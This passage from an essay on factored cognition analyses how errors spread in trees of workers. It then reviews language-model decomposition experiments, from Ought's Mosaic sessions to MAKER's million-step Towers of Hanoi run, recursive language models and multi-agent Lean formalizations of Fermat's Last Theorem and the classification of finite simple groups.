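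A simple model shows when this becomes serious. Suppose every worker asks b subquestions, the tree has d layers below the top, and a fraction q of the workers in the bottom layer write a stray message. If each worker above passes such a message on with probability p, the expected number that make it into the final answer is

q × (b × p)^d.

As the tree gets deeper, the messages die out if p is below 1/b and multiply if it is above 1/b. The table assumes two subquestions per worker and one stray message per 1,000 workers in the bottom layer.

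| Chance that each worker passes the message on | 10 layers | 20 layers | 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| 60% | 0.006 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 12 | 1,300 |

An answer can't fit 1,300 messages, so in the last case the workers near the top would be choosing among the most persuasive messages left after a very long selection process. This problem could not have shown up in a Mosaic session with a few dozen workspaces. It gets worse with scale, which Shah's optimism partly relies on.

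Restricting the replies would help. A worker who can answer only "yes" or "no" can't send an urgent message, and a rule to drop anything that doesn't answer the question could push p below the threshold. But open-ended questions need explanations, and a wrong answer that looks relevant would get past the rule. Ought's film-review judges already tended to believe what they read.

Another reader suggested letting the workers run experiments, so that false claims would fail some test before reaching the top of the tree. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a tree that could do this. He also expected copies of himself to watch out for persuasive nonsense, but wasn't confident they would succeed. Shah agreed that this kind of selection could become a major problem, but didn't think there was good real-world evidence that it makes teams worse than individuals.

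### Why companies don't work in 15-minute pieces

Unlike Ought's participants, employees can talk to each other, remember last week's work and spend months on one part of a project. If they still divide their work badly, isolated people with 15 minutes each should do worse, which is a good reason to take Wentworth's argument seriously.

But companies rarely try to divide work as finely as Ought did, because they pay by the hour. A firm whose methods had an overhead of 20 would pay 20 salaries for one person's work and soon go bankrupt, even if every answer was right. That no successful company works this way is strong evidence that dividing work so finely is expensive when people do it, but much weaker evidence that it is impossible. Christiano's scheme relies on machines to lower the cost.

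When nobody can split a problem, a company can also simply give it to one person for as long as it takes. A tree of workers would fail on an unsplittable problem only if the problem is too big for a single worker. Many problems might be too big for a worker with 15 minutes, but a worker who could read a whole book and think about it for a month could handle far more of them.

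## Language models in place of the participants

Ought's participants stood in for AI systems that now exist, and researchers have used those systems to divide up work on a scale no group of volunteers could match. In 2026, teams of language models wrote computer-checked versions of two of the most famous proofs in mathematics. But those models were far more capable than the workers Ought had imagined, could see much more of the problem, and followed proofs that people had already found.

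A language model is closer to Ought's idealised worker than a person is. Copies of a model all have the same skills and background knowledge, and they don't get tired. A copy that starts with an empty context (the text a model is given to work from) has no information about the rest of the tree, whereas Mosaic participants could remember the passage from their last workspace. An experimenter can also easily give a model the same subtask 1,000 times to measure how often it makes a mistake.

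Identical workers make the same mistakes, so voting helps less. The votes of Kohli's nine models were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Models' skill at each step also differs from a person's. A model may correctly answer questions about anything in the graduate textbook that Ought's workers had no time to open, yet lose count of the items in a long list. If a tree of such workers succeeds, the reason may be that the problem was split up, or that each worker could have done most of it alone. Telling which requires comparing the tree with a single model that gets the whole problem and a similar amount of computing.

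### Early tests

EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, made an early attempt with nested arithmetic, where the brackets already show how to split the problem. Ought moved on to questions about scientific papers in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023). Its staff wrote a program that divided a question among several model calls. They then repeatedly looked for the step that failed most and split or reworded it. This raised accuracy from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% at judging whether patients had stuck to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. People who could see the whole task and its failures designed all of these decompositions.

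In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) had a model write its own subquestions and answer each one in a fresh context. They wanted to know whether the reasoning was faithful, meaning that the answer depends on the steps the model writes down. You can test this by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Using separate contexts made the reasoning more faithful than writing out all the steps at once, but the answers were somewhat less accurate.

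### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. You have to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system called MAKER made all of those moves correctly.

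A model that made one mistake per million moves would have only a 35% chance of reaching the end. MAKER therefore gave every move to new agents, meaning separate runs of a model. Each agent saw the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. The system kept collecting answers until one was k votes ahead of any other, and threw out those that showed signs of trouble, such as being far too long.

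If each agent is right with probability p, and all the mistaken ones choose the same wrong move, that move wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

For agents that are right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing the puzzle, and a lead of four gives 99%. A lead of four takes only about four answers per move on average. (This assumes independent mistakes.)

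So a very long chain of tiny steps can be reliable, which was far from obvious after Ought's film reviews. But the researchers supplied both the decomposition and a rule that determines every move. The smallest disk moves in the same direction on every other turn, and each turn in between uses the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Ought's film-review judges had to decide what a critic meant by "brats", but each subtask here fits in a few lines, has one right answer, and is easy enough for most workers to get right, which makes it close to ideal for voting.

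### Models that choose their own split

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, had the model do the splitting. They stored the text of the problem outside the model's context. The top-level model was given only the text's length, its opening, and instructions for accessing the rest. It then wrote code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send questions about the pieces to other models.

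This is close to Mosaic with its pointers, but Mosaic participants had to type every subquestion, while the top-level model can write a short loop that applies the same question to 1,000 pieces and stores the answers without the model having to read them.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, at the top and the cheaper GPT-5-mini below. They tried four tasks:

- answering questions about the files of a large program
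- answering questions whose evidence is spread over several of 1,000 documents
- labelling the entries in a long list and adding up the labels
- finding all the pairs of entries in such a list that meet some condition.

The last task gets large quickly. If 500 people each send in a trivia question, and you want every pair of people who both asked about a place, there are 124,750 pairs to consider. A sensible split is to use small language model calls to label the 500 questions and ordinary code to pair the people.

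| | Program files | Documents | List | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| With code, but no calls to other models | 58 | 88 | 36 | 44 |
| One layer of calls | 62 | 91 | 56 | 58 |
| Two layers | 66 | 92 | 57 | 66 |
| Three layers | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76 |

(The first three columns are the percentage of correct answers, while the score for pairs penalises both missing pairs and wrong ones.)

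GPT-5 scored zero on the documents because they didn't fit in its context. It also failed almost completely on pairs, even though that text was only 32,000 tokens long, or roughly 24,000 words, and GPT-5 could read 272,000 tokens. A tree of workers that each saw only part of the problem scored 76. None of Ought's experiments showed such a clear advantage for decomposition.

On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from searching the text with code. The top-level model scored 58 and 88 without calling other models, and OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent that got the text as a file, scored 94 on the documents. The list task is different because a model has to read and judge nearly every entry, which code can't do. Without calls to other models, the score on that task fell below that of GPT-5 alone.

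The extra cost was modest. On the list, one layer of calls cost three times as much per question as asking GPT-5 directly, and two layers cost eight times as much. On the pairs, three layers cost 2.4 times as much. The overhead in Mosaic was probably around 20 times, though the comparison is loose because a cheaper model did much of the work here.

Calling other models didn't always help. When Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, filled every role, adding a layer of calls lowered the score on program files from 66 to 56. But models can learn to split problems better. Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller model on 1,000 examples of a larger one working this way, and its scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28%, even though the examples came from other subjects. Ought had likewise wanted a stable group of participants so that they could improve with practice.

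### When seeing less helps

Isolation deprives a worker of information, but it can also improve what the worker learns. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes from a group that includes everyone who proved the theorem on recursive models. The group trained models on the same worked solutions in two ways. One kind saw the entire solution so far before writing each step. The other saw only the current subproblem and passed back only the answer. The worked solutions already contained the splits, so neither kind had to invent a decomposition.

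Suppose, as an invented example, that all the training problems look like halve(double(add(1, 2))). Adding gives 3, doubling gives 6 and halving gives 3 again. A model that sees every step can learn to copy the number from two steps earlier, which is always right in training. It will then get halve(square(4)) wrong, answering 4 instead of 8. The isolated worker that has to halve 6 can't see the earlier 3, so it has to learn to halve.

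The models with access to everything needed more examples than the isolated models, but eventually matched them on problems like the training ones. Their accuracy fell sharply on problems only modestly longer, while the isolated models stayed accurate on much longer ones.

Ought didn't have this argument for small contexts. It mostly concerns distillation, the training step in Christiano's scheme, because people who already know how to halve a number benefit less from having the rest of the page hidden.

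### Teams against single agents

Many comparisons make a team of models look better than it is by letting it do more work than a single model. Anthropic's multi-agent research tool beat a single copy of Claude Opus 4 by 90% on an internal test, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens, according to Epoch AI, an AI research institute.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave teams and single agents the same tools and token budgets, in 180 combinations of model, task and type of team. In their centralised teams, a lead agent split up the task, gave the parts to other agents and combined the results. On financial analysis, where one agent can look into costs while another looks into sales, these teams scored about 81% higher than a single agent.

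On a planning task based on Minecraft, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Making an object in the game takes a series of moves, and each move changes which materials are left for the next. Agents that share the job have to keep updating each other on what they have done, and every message uses tokens that a single agent could use for planning.

The relay had the same problem when programmers spent most of a ten-minute turn reading. These agents read far faster than any programmer, but their budget is measured in text, so reading faster doesn't help. Some of the overhead therefore seems inherent in dividing up tasks where every step depends on the last.

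The opposite extreme is a search in which no agent depends on another, so an agent that misses something doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic had agents look for security flaws in software, either as a coordinated group or separately in places it had assigned them in advance. In the core parts of the code, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw and found only 12 of the same flaws.

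### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,511 pieces

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, more than 350 years after Fermat wrote down the claim. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this version contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines.

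The agents coordinated through a platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues describe in *Prove2Me* (2026). Each task is a single mathematical statement. An agent can disprove the statement, prove it outright, or prove it assuming some simpler statements are true. The simpler statements then become tasks open to anyone, and once agents have proved them all, the platform marks the original as proved too.

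Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem about cubes. If you choose more than half of the corners of an ordinary cube, some chosen corner has at least two chosen neighbours. In n dimensions, some chosen corner has at least √n of them. The proof uses eigenvalues, which are numbers that measure how strongly a square table of numbers stretches things in certain directions, and it needs three lemmas:

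1. There is a table describing the n-dimensional cube, with one row and one column per corner, in which half of the eigenvalues are √n and the other half −√n.
2. If you delete some rows and the matching columns of such a table, the eigenvalues can only move within certain limits.
3. The largest eigenvalue of what remains is never greater than the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen corner has.

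If you keep more than half of the rows, the second lemma guarantees that the remaining matrix has an eigenvalue of at least √n, and the third lemma then gives a corner with at least √n neighbours. Someone can prove the second lemma without knowing that the larger problem is about cubes, so it is a good example of a self-contained subtask.

The pieces were small compared with the whole proof but much larger than Ought's. Anthropic reported that the agents wrote about six billion tokens. Including planning and failed attempts, that is roughly 200,000 tokens for every theorem in the final proof, about the length of two novels, whereas a judge in the album-review game could read 650 characters. The agents could also search everything that others had proved, read explanations in ordinary language, and send each other messages.

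Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. Lean then checked each proof, but only against the statements directly beneath it, so it could miss circular reasoning. If one agent proves A from B and another proves B from A, both proofs are valid, but neither statement has been established. Anthropic therefore rebuilt the whole proof as a single project after the run and confirmed the result with two outside checking programs.

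The agents who reviewed statements made mistakes. On the last day, one of them approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. That evening an agent objected to a second lemma, and the reviewer who had approved it found that the review had cancelled a term on the wrong side. These reviewers were fallible like Ought's judges, but their errors did less harm. Nobody can prove a false statement in Lean, so approving one wastes effort without making the final result wrong.

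### A thousand agents and a 15,000-page proof

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me. The team had 999 helpers and one lead agent, which was told only to split up the problem and hand out the parts. The agents kept their files in a shared repository and used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. They finished in 28.7 hours, with a third as many output tokens as the first team and a proof one-seventh as long.

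The researchers gave this team 60 statements (the theorem and 59 milestones toward it), the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first run. The top of the tree, where a bad split does the most damage, was therefore already in place. Because the team had this head start and a newer model, we can't tell from this run how much of the saving came from having 1,000 agents.

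The company Axiom Math took on an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and the classification is a complete list of the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

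Axiom also began with a plan. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the blueprint that the agents received, which has 108 milestones and draws on 139 papers and books. A Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), reports that the system split the work into about 380 small tasks. That comes to 113,000 lines per task, so either the agents divided the tasks much further or the tasks were far larger than Ought's.

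Most of the errors in the published articles were minor, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the articles. The worst was in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the project needed a different approach and proved a new theorem in the process. 虎嗅网 reports that the repair built on the mathematician Solomon's theory from 1976, and that Solomon and Lyons, who had both worked on the classification for decades, collaborated on it. This is only one case, but it fits the argument that a group's success on hard problems depends on the concepts its members bring.

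### Which of Ought's difficulties remain

Ought's groups kept running out of time, which is much less of a problem with language models. In one case, 22 people worked on a tree for over two months without reaching a verdict, while the 1,000 agents needed little more than a day for Fermat's Last Theorem. Uneven skill and lack of practice also matter less, since developers can train a model once and then copy it.

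Language models can lose track of the work too. Players in the relay spent whole turns reading ten-page documents, and Claude's first attempts at Fermat went wrong in a very similar way. Anthropic says the agents had some early success, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts contributed only about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. Switching to Prove2Me, which maps which statements are ready to work on, fixed the problem. Since a better tool removed the same mess here, the relay's messy notes were probably a human limit. There were also simpler tool failures. Martin reports that more than half of the trial runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because they shared one machine and it ran out of memory or other resources.

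Lean deals with several failures. The bug in the step-number puzzle survived 41 turns because nobody could be sure of the code they had inherited, but Lean would have rejected any proof that the faulty program counted correctly. Ought's judges accepted the claim that a critic was pleased about a film's politics because the subclaims sounded convincing together, whereas Prove2Me accepts a split only after an agent proves that the simpler statements imply the harder one. Even the obfuscated arguments that defeated Barnes and Christiano's debaters would fail, because Lean checks every step, including the flawed one that nobody can find. But somebody has to write out every step, which took 13 million lines for a proof that Wiles published in 129 pages.

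Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. Prove2Me leaves this judgment to people and uses factored evaluation to help them. An agent translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics without having seen the original, so it can't read the intended meaning into the code. A person then compares its translation with the original.

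Most fields outside mathematics and software have no equivalent of Lean. If an argument about eye surgery or a film were split up, a judge would still have to decide each step, with all the disagreement that Ought found. The mathematical projects also had no malicious expert, so they provide little evidence about how well models would judge each other's arguments if some of them were trying to deceive.

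Duplication is still a problem. In an assessment of the first Fermat proof published by Anthropic, Claude attributed it to agents proving each piece in isolation. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Copies make up about a fifth of all lines in the proof files, which is a tolerable overhead for a machine.

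A subtler drawback of isolation is that workers can't draw on what was learned from other problems. The agents avoided this because they weren't very isolated. On the tenth day of the first run, one agent took over a step that another had expected to take weeks. It finished in two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because a proof it had written two days earlier already contained the hard part in a different form. The same day, a reviewer noticed that a statement that had looked fairly hard followed in a few lines from two lemmas the team had already proved. The engineer who replied to Wentworth had predicted that the best solution to one problem often lies in another. A worker who saw only the statement, and forgot everything after each task, would probably have spent much longer on it.

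Skilled workers also need tasks split into fewer pieces. Chen and colleagues compare two projects that wrote Lean code from textbooks. The first, a centralised project, used 30,000 agents and an estimated $100,000 to write 130,000 lines. The later one, on their own platform, used six agents to write 151,000 lines from a different textbook, on two consumer subscriptions that cost about $400. The later project had both newer models and a better platform, and Chen and colleagues can't say which mattered more. If it was mainly the models, then AI progress is lowering the cost of decomposition partly by reducing the need for it.

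The difficulty these projects test least is finding a good split without seeing the whole problem. A published proof is already a decomposition, made by people who spent years on it. Zhang and colleagues' models found their own splits, but nearly any way of dividing a list of trivia questions works. Every copy of a model has also, in effect, already learned the course material that Ought's workers had no time to learn in their 15 minutes.

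Models no longer need a human proof to follow. Anthropic contrasts its Fermat project with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. Such a result supports factored cognition only if the reasoning was divided among workers who each saw part of the problem. Factored generation was supposed to remove the need for an expert such as a single model that learned the field in training and then thinks about a problem for days.
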